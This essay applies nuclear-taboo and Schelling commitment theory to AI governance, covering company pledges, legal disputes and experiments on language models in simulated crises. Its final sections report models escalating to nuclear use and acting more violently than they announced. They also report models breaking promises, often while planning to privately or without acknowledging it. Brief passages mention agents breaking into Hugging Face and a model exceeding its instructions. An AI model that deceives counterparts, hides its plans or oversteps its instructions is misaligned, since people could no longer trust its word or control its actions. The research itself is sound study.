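*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a larger experiment with 2,957 Americans from a paid online panel. The researchers varied how many soldiers the United States would lose if the ground war continued, from no stated number to 40,000. As the losses rose, support for a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians increased from 13.8 to 50 per cent, and support for one that would kill 2 million increased from 14.8 to 35.9 per cent.

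The researchers then asked everyone to choose between the ground war and the two strikes. Among people who had first seen only the larger strike, total support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40 per cent, because many now chose the smaller one. One respondent called it "kind of like a bargain". Among those who had first seen only the smaller strike, total support hardly changed. Schelling's colleagues had feared that small nuclear weapons would tempt governments into nuclear use, and here a smaller option did make some people more willing to support it.

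These surveys are weak evidence about what governments would do. Respondents in the 2026 experiment read a summary that didn't mention retaliation, and ordinary citizens don't order nuclear strikes. Other experiments have found more restraint. When Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran an earlier survey with questions about ethics and the laws of war, they found that norms against targeting civilians did constrain opinion. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found that Russians opposed even a demonstration explosion in an unpopulated area.

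### Why the reason for restraint matters

In *Nuclear Shibboleths*, Goddard and Larkin (2025) complained that such research usually examines only whether people hold back out of self-interest or morality. The self-interested explanation contains two ideas that researchers often merge. The first is that retaliation would be so destructive that even a small chance of it deters. The second is that retaliation must be credible. It deters only if the enemy believes it will come, so a government needs weapons it might really use.

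Goddard and Larkin found that most researchers distinguish two moral reasons, the taboo on nuclear weapons and the rule against killing civilians. But they thought these researchers treated norms as fixed rules, even though people constantly argue over what a norm means and which should prevail.

This matters because new nuclear weapons could kill far fewer people. The American B61-12 bomb has an adjustable yield and may land within five metres of its target. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an American attack on China's missile silos would kill 3 to 4 million people with older weapons, but might kill as few as 700 with precise ones. The table summarises Goddard and Larkin's predictions.

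| What holds governments back | Effect of precise nuclear weapons on the chance of use |
|---|---|
| The cost of retaliation | Higher, because both sides expect less damage |
| The credibility of retaliation | Lower, because the threat is easier to believe |
| A taboo on any nuclear use | Little change |
| The rule against killing civilians | Higher, because a strike could spare most of them |
| Norms that people dispute | Depends on who wins the argument |

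Campaigners can weaken their own case by condemning nuclear weapons mainly for killing indiscriminately, because supporters of precise nuclear weapons can reply that the objection doesn't apply to those weapons. A taboo on AI would have the same problem if its supporters based it on a fault that developers could claim to have fixed. For example, a company could answer a campaign against "uncontrollable" AI by publishing a test that its newest model had passed.

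### How AI differs

The nuclear taboo forbids using nuclear weapons but allows countries to possess them. Nine countries keep nuclear weapons and train people to fire them, so each can observe the taboo and still retaliate if another country breaks it. A developer that obeyed a ban on developing some kind of AI would have no comparable system if a rival cheated. Governments have agreed to bans on possession before, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 convention banning such weapons.

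The tradition also followed two attacks known worldwide. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, whom Schelling quoted, thought Hiroshima was acquiring something like the force of a religious event. AI has caused no comparable disaster. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 alarmed many people in the industry but killed nobody. Even a disaster might not be enough to create a taboo, since most Americans approved of the atomic bombings at first and it took years of campaigning to change how people saw the weapon. A disaster could also lead frightened governments to build more powerful AI of their own.

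Finally, firing a nuclear weapon is a rare and unmistakable act, while companies earn money every day from developing AI. Suppose a government would gain 50 over ten years from keeping a rule. It should keep the rule if it has only one chance in that time to gain 10 by breaking it, but not if it could gain 10 every year, for a total of 100. A taboo on AI would therefore be easier to maintain if it covered a narrow act that developers rarely had reason to perform.

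### Restraint that came before use

People have sometimes left a dangerous technology unbuilt before any disaster occurred. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, collected examples in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread "death dust". States started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

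One of the delays that Maas lists depended entirely on a mistaken expectation. For centuries, people in England did not pursue mechanised sawmills because they believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A belief that something is forbidden can evidently restrain people even when nobody enforces a ban, though this is more likely when no competitor knows that the belief is false.

Maas argues that historians undercount cases of restraint, because abandoned weapons plans leave few records and people later assume that they would never have worked. This is a good reason not to treat every technology as inevitable. But a list of abandoned projects can't show how often restraint succeeds, and many of these projects ended because of cost, infighting or the lack of a clear need. Maas found only a few in which the main reason seemed to be concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure.

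Restraint was easier when a project would take a long time, might not pay off and had no profitable uses along the way. It also helped if one institution controlled the technology or the public disliked it. In August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Maas judged these conditions to be absent or weaker for AI. Teller's bomb had no customers, whereas the profits available while developing AI have become much larger since Maas wrote.

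### Human control of nuclear and military decisions

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This rule resembles the nuclear tradition more closely than any other proposal for AI. It forbids one rare act, lets both countries keep their arsenals and requires no company to give up a product. It also addresses a plausible danger, since language models have readily used nuclear weapons in simulated crises. Soviet planners showed similar restraint in the 1980s, when they considered a fully automatic system for retaliating if their leaders were dead but chose a version that left the final step to officers in a bunker.

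The nuclear tradition built up a visible record because everyone could see each year pass without a nuclear explosion. A rule that an officer must make the decision to launch can't build up such a record, because neither country can inspect the other's command system.

The two countries have since discussed a broader rule with a less definite boundary. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), a list of results from President Xi's visit to Washington in September, includes a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It contains no pledge about human control of weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, then told CNBC that they had agreed on one. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes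 three versions of it from the same interview:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first covers every military decision, while the other two cover only major ones, so each government can decide which ones are major. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since an officer with only seconds to approve the AI's targets is involved but may just accept them. Bessent did not mention nuclear launch in the reported remarks, so it is unclear whether the two presidents repeated the narrower promise of 2024.

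Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Schelling thought, though, that tacit conventions are sometimes harder to destroy than written ones, since nobody can tear them up. But the nuclear convention needed no written text because everyone knows what a nuclear explosion is. Governments would have to define human involvement before they could form the same expectations about it.

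### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision about each one. Campaigners have been trying to stigmatise such weapons for more than a decade, much as the antinuclear movement Tannenwald describes did with the bomb. Their moral principle is simply that a machine should not decide to kill a person, but it is much less clear which weapons violate it. Warships have long carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and some drones now steer themselves for the last part of an attack. Investigators can seldom tell from the wreckage whether a person or a program chose the target.

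Supporters of autonomous weapons can also appeal to a competing norm. Goddard and Larkin describe how drones weakened the norm against assassination, because officials could argue that precise strikes prevented terrorism and spared civilians. If autonomous weapons prove more accurate than soldiers, governments can defend them the same way.

Campaigners can stigmatise a weapon that armies already use, as they did with anti-personnel landmines. Most countries have joined the 1997 treaty that bans these mines. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty after Russia invaded Ukraine, because they decided they might need mines again. A taboo on autonomous weapons would face similar pressure in any war where such weapons gave one side an advantage.

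### Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people outside the field such as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Tannenwald's history suggests that such broad support for a prohibition could matter even while the leading governments resist.

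However, the proposed prohibition on superintelligence would be closer to a safety rule than to a taboo, because it would end once enough scientists and citizens were satisfied. The nuclear convention has no agreed condition under which a first strike becomes acceptable. Having such a condition makes the prohibition easier to support for people who eventually want the benefits of superintelligence. But a government that wanted to proceed could argue that the condition had been met by claiming that its own scientists had reached a consensus.

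Time may not strengthen a taboo on dangerous AI either. The 19 years without nuclear use that Johnson cited impressed people because presidents had nuclear weapons available during dangerous crises and chose not to use them. As far as anyone knows, nobody can yet build superintelligence, so a year without it is no evidence that anyone is holding back. A record of restraint could begin earlier if a company that could hand its AI research over to AI publicly declined to and let outsiders check.

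## Can a company commit itself as a state can?

A company that publicly declined to hand its research over to AI would still have to convince its rivals that it would not change its mind. Schelling drew his methods for making commitments believable from business as well as war, including the board that gives its buyer a price limit and the union leader who stakes a reputation on a wage demand. But he wrote mainly about superpowers, and AI companies differ from them in ways that affect how believable their promises are.

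| What matters for a commitment | A superpower | A frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Leaders, legislators and courts, who may disagree | Usually the chief executive, if the board and staff go along |
| How long it lasts | Generations, though its leaders change | It can merge or fail, and its staff can leave to found a rival |
| Control over its own future options | It can repeal its own laws | It can sign binding contracts, but a government can override its choices |
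| Power to punish cheating | Sanctions, sabotage and force | Racing, suing or complaining to a regulator |
| Authority above it | None | Courts and regulators |

Companies gain most from the last row. If the United States broke a promise to China to limit training, no court could make it pay, whereas a customer can sue an AI company that breaks a contract. Some of the companies' public promises also have legal force. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Under the California law, a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer can weaken the framework at any time without penalty, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

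Employees can make a company keep a promise or break it. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in those practices. But when OpenAI's board used its legal authority to dismiss Altman in November 2023, nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board could not run the company without them, so it took him back within a week.

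Shareholders may also object to a slowdown. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, but, as Fortune explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026), a trust elects most of the board and the co-founders control almost every other vote. Shareholders can sell, but they can't easily replace managers who slow down. This gives Anthropic's leaders more freedom both to keep promises and to break them.

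### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic won a contract with the US Department of Defense, and Claude became the first frontier model authorised for the government's classified networks. According to Fudan University, Anthropic kept two red lines, barring Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 it refused to remove them. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from another company. Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, points out that the Pentagon instead invoked a rarely used law, designated Anthropic a national security risk and tried to stop the use of its products immediately.

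This was compellence, since the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to give something up and imposed a penalty well beyond the loss of the contract. Suppose Anthropic would have lost 30 in trust among its staff and customers by dropping the limits, 10 from losing the contract, and another 40 from the designation if the courts let it stand. If *p* is the chance that they do, the average loss from refusing is 10 + 40*p*, so refusing is better when *p* is below 50 per cent. Without courts, *p* would be 1 and Anthropic would do better to give in. A small country under similar pressure from a superpower would be in that position.

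Anthropic went to court in March 2026 and has had mixed results. It had to bring two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation on 26 March, rejecting what she called the "Orwellian notion" behind branding an American company in this way (SiliconANGLE, *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting*, 2026). Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, covered a July hearing on whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its speech. In August the court found that it had, and that this was unconstitutional (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026).

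The federal appeals court in Washington heard the other case. In April it left the second designation in place, while accepting that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). At a hearing in May, Judge Karen Henderson described the Pentagon's actions as "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). Her two colleagues upheld the designation on 25 September. They reasoned that balancing the risks of new technology is the defence secretary's job, according to the summary in Krumins (2026), *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

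Anthropic kept its limits throughout, which is much better evidence that it can keep a promise than anything it has written about pacing. It helped that the limits, unlike a promise to slow down, were narrow and public, so everyone would have noticed if Anthropic had given in. They also did not depend on what its rivals did, whereas a promise to slow down would.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority in the September judgment accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A company can guarantee how customers use its models only if it keeps some control over them after the sale, but a government may see that control as a reason not to rely on the company.

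### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

A government can quickly change a company's options. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to the company's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department lifted the order on 30 June after a review.

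Nobody could do this to the United States or China, so a company's promise to pause could be much firmer than a superpower's if a government stood ready to enforce it. But a government can also use the same power to prevent a company from keeping its promises. For example, no contract could have enabled Anthropic to guarantee its customers uninterrupted access to Fable 5.

An order of this kind is also a poor basis for coordination. The government did not publish it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so rivals could not tell exactly what would bring them similar treatment. Nolan reported that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials thought it had similar capabilities. The government also did not act as a single player. In March one department tried to get rid of Anthropic's technology as a national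 security risk, and in June another tried to keep it out of foreign hands.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI chose on its own to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). It was more persistent than earlier models but more likely to exceed its instructions. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models. It had also announced a pause in August, when it had preliminary evidence that a coming model might reach the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework.

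Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI with accepting a real commercial cost. OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, while some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. But it planned to use the same underlying model for later versions, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* (2026). The delay was more like a manufacturer's decision not to sell a faulty product than a slowdown of the AI race.

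It was also not a commitment in Schelling's sense, because OpenAI did what it thought best at the time. If GPT-6.1 had passed its tests and a rival had been about to overtake OpenAI, nothing would have obliged OpenAI to wait. OpenAI may also have given up less by pausing training than it seemed to. It was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company that short of computing power can use some of what a pause frees up for other work.

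### What Anthropic's voluntary steps would cost to reverse

In his November essay, Amodei announced several steps Anthropic had taken without waiting for a law or its rivals. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) gives the fullest list. The table adds an estimate of what Anthropic would lose by going back on each.

| Step | Cost of reversing it | Who would notice |
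|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining of the next models from November to January, or longer if safety work is behind | Little, though the weeks already lost are gone | Staff and evaluators |
| Hold back general release of new frontier models until filters against misuse improve | Some criticism; releasing them would earn money | Everyone |
| Move more than 100 technical staff to safety work, after dozens earlier | Disruption, and perhaps resignations | Staff and evaluators |
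| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors | Almost nothing | Staff and evaluators |
| Give outside evaluators the access of employees | Widespread suspicion | Everyone |

Anthropic also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. The company would have no reason to reverse those fixes, but they do not restrain it either.

The delay in pretraining is a real sacrifice. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a delay of that length would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. But the delay creates no penalty for speeding up again in February.

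The 14-day wait is a smaller sacrifice than 14 days of lost research, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 20 per cent faster, waiting 14 days to use it would delay the next model by just over two days. If it would double the speed of research, the delay would be seven days. Amodei recommended that a law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and with the same doubling, a 90-day wait would cause a 45-day delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interpreted the gap between his recommendation and Anthropic's 14 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it, but it could just as easily shorten it.

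Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their $83 offering price the week before, but they rose about 8 per cent to nearly $99 on the morning of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and shareholders might react differently if a rival overtook the company during a delay.

Dismissing the evaluators would be the hardest step to explain, and their presence makes it harder to abandon the other measures in secret. Those other measures rest on Anthropic's reputation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. Amodei called the measures first steps that he hopes to "formalize over time", conceding that they are not yet binding.

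Companies could still begin the reciprocal restraint that Schelling recommended for arms control. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that OpenAI said on the same day that it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. Each company now has some reason to extend its delay if the other does. But because of competition law, they can't simply sign an agreement to do so.

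### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids companies from agreeing to restrain trade. Rivals who agree to fix prices or limit output usually break the law whatever their motive, and executives can go to prison for it. An agreement to develop products more slowly looks uncomfortably similar. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and the carmakers settled by promising not to conspire in this way.

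A good purpose may not be a sufficient defence in an antitrust case. A society of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. Courts are more tolerant of joint safety standards, so agreeing on tests would be less risky for AI companies than agreeing on how fast to develop AI. This fits Amodei's statement in September that only "some forms of coordination" were legally difficult and needed the government's support. No court has ruled on a pact to slow down AI, but a company that lost such a case could owe its customers three times their losses. If those losses were $2 billion, a 10 per cent chance of losing in court would mean an expected cost of $600 million.

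Companies may lawfully slow down if each decides for itself, even if it takes account of what the others are doing. But a public offer to slow down if a rival does can create legal trouble even if the rival never replies. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had told investors that it would raise prices, and would return to a price war if its only competitor did not follow. The commission treated this conditional commitment as an invitation to collude. A safety pledge is easier to defend than a price increase, but the more exactly a company states what it wants from its rivals, the more its pledge resembles Valassis's statement. Legal caution may therefore partly explain why companies are vague about pacing.

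The government could remove much of this problem. Under the Defense Production Act, it can approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and protect the participants from competition claims. It did so in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Congress could also pass a narrow exemption for AI safety, although Hanley and Rao's suspicion of the industry's motives would be a reason to have officials attend the companies' discussions. An American exemption would not protect the companies from European competition law. The simplest solution is a law that sets the limits itself, because companies would then need no agreement with each other. American law also allows competitors to lobby together for such a law.

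### Which devices can hold a company to its word

Staking a reputation works when a promise is specific and a breach would be obvious, as with Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons. Reputation was not enough to preserve the company's earlier promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did, a promise that became harder to keep as competition increased. A promise to "pace" development is weaker still, since a company can claim to be pacing at almost any speed.

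Delegation works only if the delegate controls something the company needs. OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss its chief executive, but the staff had more real power. Embedded evaluators can report that a company is speeding up, but they can't stop it. A cloud provider could stop it if the company signed a contract that capped its computing power until the evaluators approved. The provider would have to be willing to give up the extra sales.

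Contracts share a weakness that Schelling noticed in the house buyer's bet, which is that the other party can agree to cancel. Suppose a company would gain $500 million by breaking a promise to slow down, and has pledged to pay a charity $1 billion if it does. The company would rather keep the promise than pay. But the charity gets nothing if the promise is kept, so it might accept $10 million to cancel the pledge. The pledge is safe only if the beneficiary cares more about the slowdown than about the money, or if there are too many beneficiaries to buy off. Rivals who contract with each other can also release each other whenever both want to race.

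Handing the decision to a regulator is the most promising commitment device, because a company could not pay to cancel the arrangement and its American rivals would have to slow down too. After GPT-6.1 was shelved, Jackson argued that companies should not make such decisions at all, given their incentives to release models. The companies say they would accept limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei wants the government to be able to block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities.

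A regulator can restrain companies only as much as its government wants to, and in 2026 the American government punished a company for limiting what the military could do with its AI. A law on pacing could exempt military projects, or Congress could repeal it if China seemed to be catching up. Chinese leaders would therefore have good reason to believe that OpenAI and Anthropic would obey the law, but much less reason to believe that the United States would keep it.

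## What experiments show about AI systems in crises and bargaining

Researchers can run an AI system through the same simulated crisis many times, which they can't do with leaders in a real one like the Cuban missile crisis. They have mostly tested large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. These experiments are the closest thing to direct evidence on whether AI agents would threaten, promise and coordinate as Schelling expected people to.

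### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

An experiment by Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, drew alarming headlines in early 2026. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

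On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced what it would do and privately chose its actual move. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Actions in the nuclear part of the list had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more violent. Only the side whose action escalated this way knew it was an accident.

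Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other 12 ended at an announced turn, and the side holding more territory at that point won. The table's win counts exclude the three games between identical models.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
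| Action matched the announcement | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action was more violent than announced | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action was less violent than announced | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |

At low levels of violence, 84 per cent of Claude's announcements matched its actions. At middle levels, its actions went further than its announcements 70 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between games with and without a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns, then chose a series of nuclear strikes on the nineteenth, when its opponent, Gemini, had expected a conventional attack. An accident turned the strikes into all-out war.

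GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against other models, but none of the four without a deadline. If the wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, the chance of this would have been about 3 per cent, so the pattern is probably not luck. But the deadline may not explain it, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. In one of these scenarios, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation.

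### What the game rewarded

Payne concluded that the nuclear taboo did not hold the models back. By his count, the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games, but he counted every action at or above "limited nuclear use" on his list, and two of the higher options are only threats to attack cities. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for a different measure, games in which both sides made nuclear signals. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2.

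The rules encouraged escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more violent action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. Unlike in Chicken, a state usually did better by matching a rival's escalation than by holding back, because matching protected its territory. The scenarios added pressure, for example by including warnings that allies would defect from a leader who backed down.

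This makes another of Payne's findings less surprising. In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight options for concession or surrender, and models that de-escalated only reduced their violence. However, they chose 45 times to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which would count as a withdrawal in a real crisis. The rules cannot explain everything, since GPT-5.2 often held back even when this was making it lose the game.

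Payne also found that threats more often provoked counter-escalation than compliance. Rivals stepped down on the next turn after 27 per cent of the 285 explicit conditional threats. The other 73 per cent include cases in which the rival stayed at the same level, which may count as compliance with a deterrent threat. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to carry them out. The figures cannot show what effect the threats had without a count of how often rivals stepped down when nobody had threatened them.

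The evidence that high mutual credibility speeds up conflict is even weaker. It comes from one game in which two copies of Claude that rated each other highly credible reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and finished on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other highly credible but played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Gemini found each other hard to believe and finished in nine turns. In Schelling's theory, believable threats bring peace only when believable assurances accompany them, and the game gave states no way to guarantee that they would not exploit a rival's restraint.

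Payne assigned each leader a personality, and one leader was unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. When Gemini described its unpredictability as a useful tool, much as Schelling might have, it was partly repeating its briefing. Payne replies that each model kept its own style whichever side it played.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that such games provide data about language models, not people. They suspect that the models escalate partly because their training texts are full of deterrence theory, including Schelling's, and contain much less about ending wars or tolerating defeat. If so, a model's talk of credibility and commitment is weak evidence that Schelling was right, because the model may have learned it from him and his readers.

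### One decision at a time

No one appears to have repeated Payne's tournament with newer models, but *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on a large set of single decisions, with no opponent and no score. The eight included GPT-5.2 and later versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne used. In the 76 crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude never did. The models threatened nuclear force much more often, at rates of 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

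Payne's 95 per cent differs partly because he counted games, and an average game contained about 31 decisions. If each decision independently had a 2 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games of that length would include nuclear use. The rest of the difference probably comes from Payne's rules, his scenarios and an opponent who also escalated.

The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers when the model was advising North Korea and 10 per cent when it was advising the United States. A rival that watched such a model in one crisis would learn little about how the model would act in the next.

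In the main test on arms control, models could only cooperate or refuse, and two of them refused about 70 per cent of the time. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject both options in a smaller test, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing conditional cooperation, the kind of offer Schelling recommended for arms control.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues put models in charge of a country that could destroy its rival without any possibility of retaliation. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. The experiment presented the choice as a move in a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. Presenting a crisis as a game may therefore remove some of the restraint that researchers want to measure.

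### Chicken, stag hunts and Prisoner's Dilemmas

*GT-HarmBench* tests 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios about dangers such as military escalation and election manipulation. Each model plays against a copy of itself. The table shows how often selected models made the choices that gave the two players the highest total payoff.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
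| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 89% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 77% | 57% |

The models did well in Chicken, apparently because the crash was bad enough to deter them. Their results in the other two games fit Schelling's theory less well. A self-interested bargainer should cooperate more in stag hunts, where cooperating is the best choice if the other side cooperates too. Gemini 3 Flash did, but GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated less. Some models seem to respond to the moral tone of a story as well as to its incentives. GPT-5.2's 31 per cent is also a reason for caution about proposals that rely on reassurance, since it often failed to cooperate with an identical model when both would have gained.

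The experimenters then added devices that might help the players cooperate. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each player helped most, raising the overall share of good outcomes by 31 percentage points. But in Chicken, letting the players exchange messages raised the share of crashes from 6 to 26 per cent, and contracts raised it to 38 per cent. Models that learned the other side would swerve often drove straight, which is the best reply to a driver who will swerve. But when both players are told that the other will swerve and neither is bound to do so, they crash.

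### Whether models find focal points

Schelling's puzzles are easy to give to AI models. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in earlier experiments. Some of those people had simply picked an answer, while others had tried to give the same answer as a stranger.

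When everyone simply picked an answer, the main group of models matched each other more often than people did. When the task was to coordinate, the models matched about as often as the Amsterdam group but clearly less often than the Nottingham group. Matching without trying to is only a sign of similar habits, whereas Schelling's respondents changed their answers when they had to coordinate. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) draws a similar distinction between choosing the first thing that comes to mind and choosing what another player would find obvious.

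The people in Nottingham often relied on cultural cues, while the models tended to choose options in the middle. When asked to choose whatever was most culturally relevant to humans, the models matched or exceeded the human level. Letting them reason for longer did not help. One model wrote increasingly elaborate arguments and then often chose the first option on a shuffled list. *GT-HarmBench* similarly found that shuffling the options in its coordination scenarios reduced success by 10.5 percentage points on average, though by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

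Aharon and colleagues also tested a bargaining game in which two players separately decide who should get each disc on a board, and both lose money on any disc they disagree about. An open model from OpenAI did about as well as a simple program that gives each disc to the nearest player. The model was paired with recordings of students' earlier choices, so the students could not react to it. These results suggest that models can use focal points visible in a problem's layout. Models would have more trouble with a focal point that depends on shared history, such as last year's terms in a wage negotiation.

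### Promises that models make and break

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models what they had publicly promised to do in a game, then let them choose in private. The models broke the promise in 56.6 per cent of cases, and most did so without acknowledging it in their written reasoning. But the researchers had assigned the promises, so the models may not have treated them as their own.

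In a second experiment, the same research group let models write their own announcements. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five played ten rounds of six different games. How often models broke their announcements depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 per cent of its announcements in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but 15.3 per cent in one where the group's reward depended on the member who made the least effort. Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from zero to 61.9 per cent. Where models broke their word most often, they had usually written in their private plans that they would.

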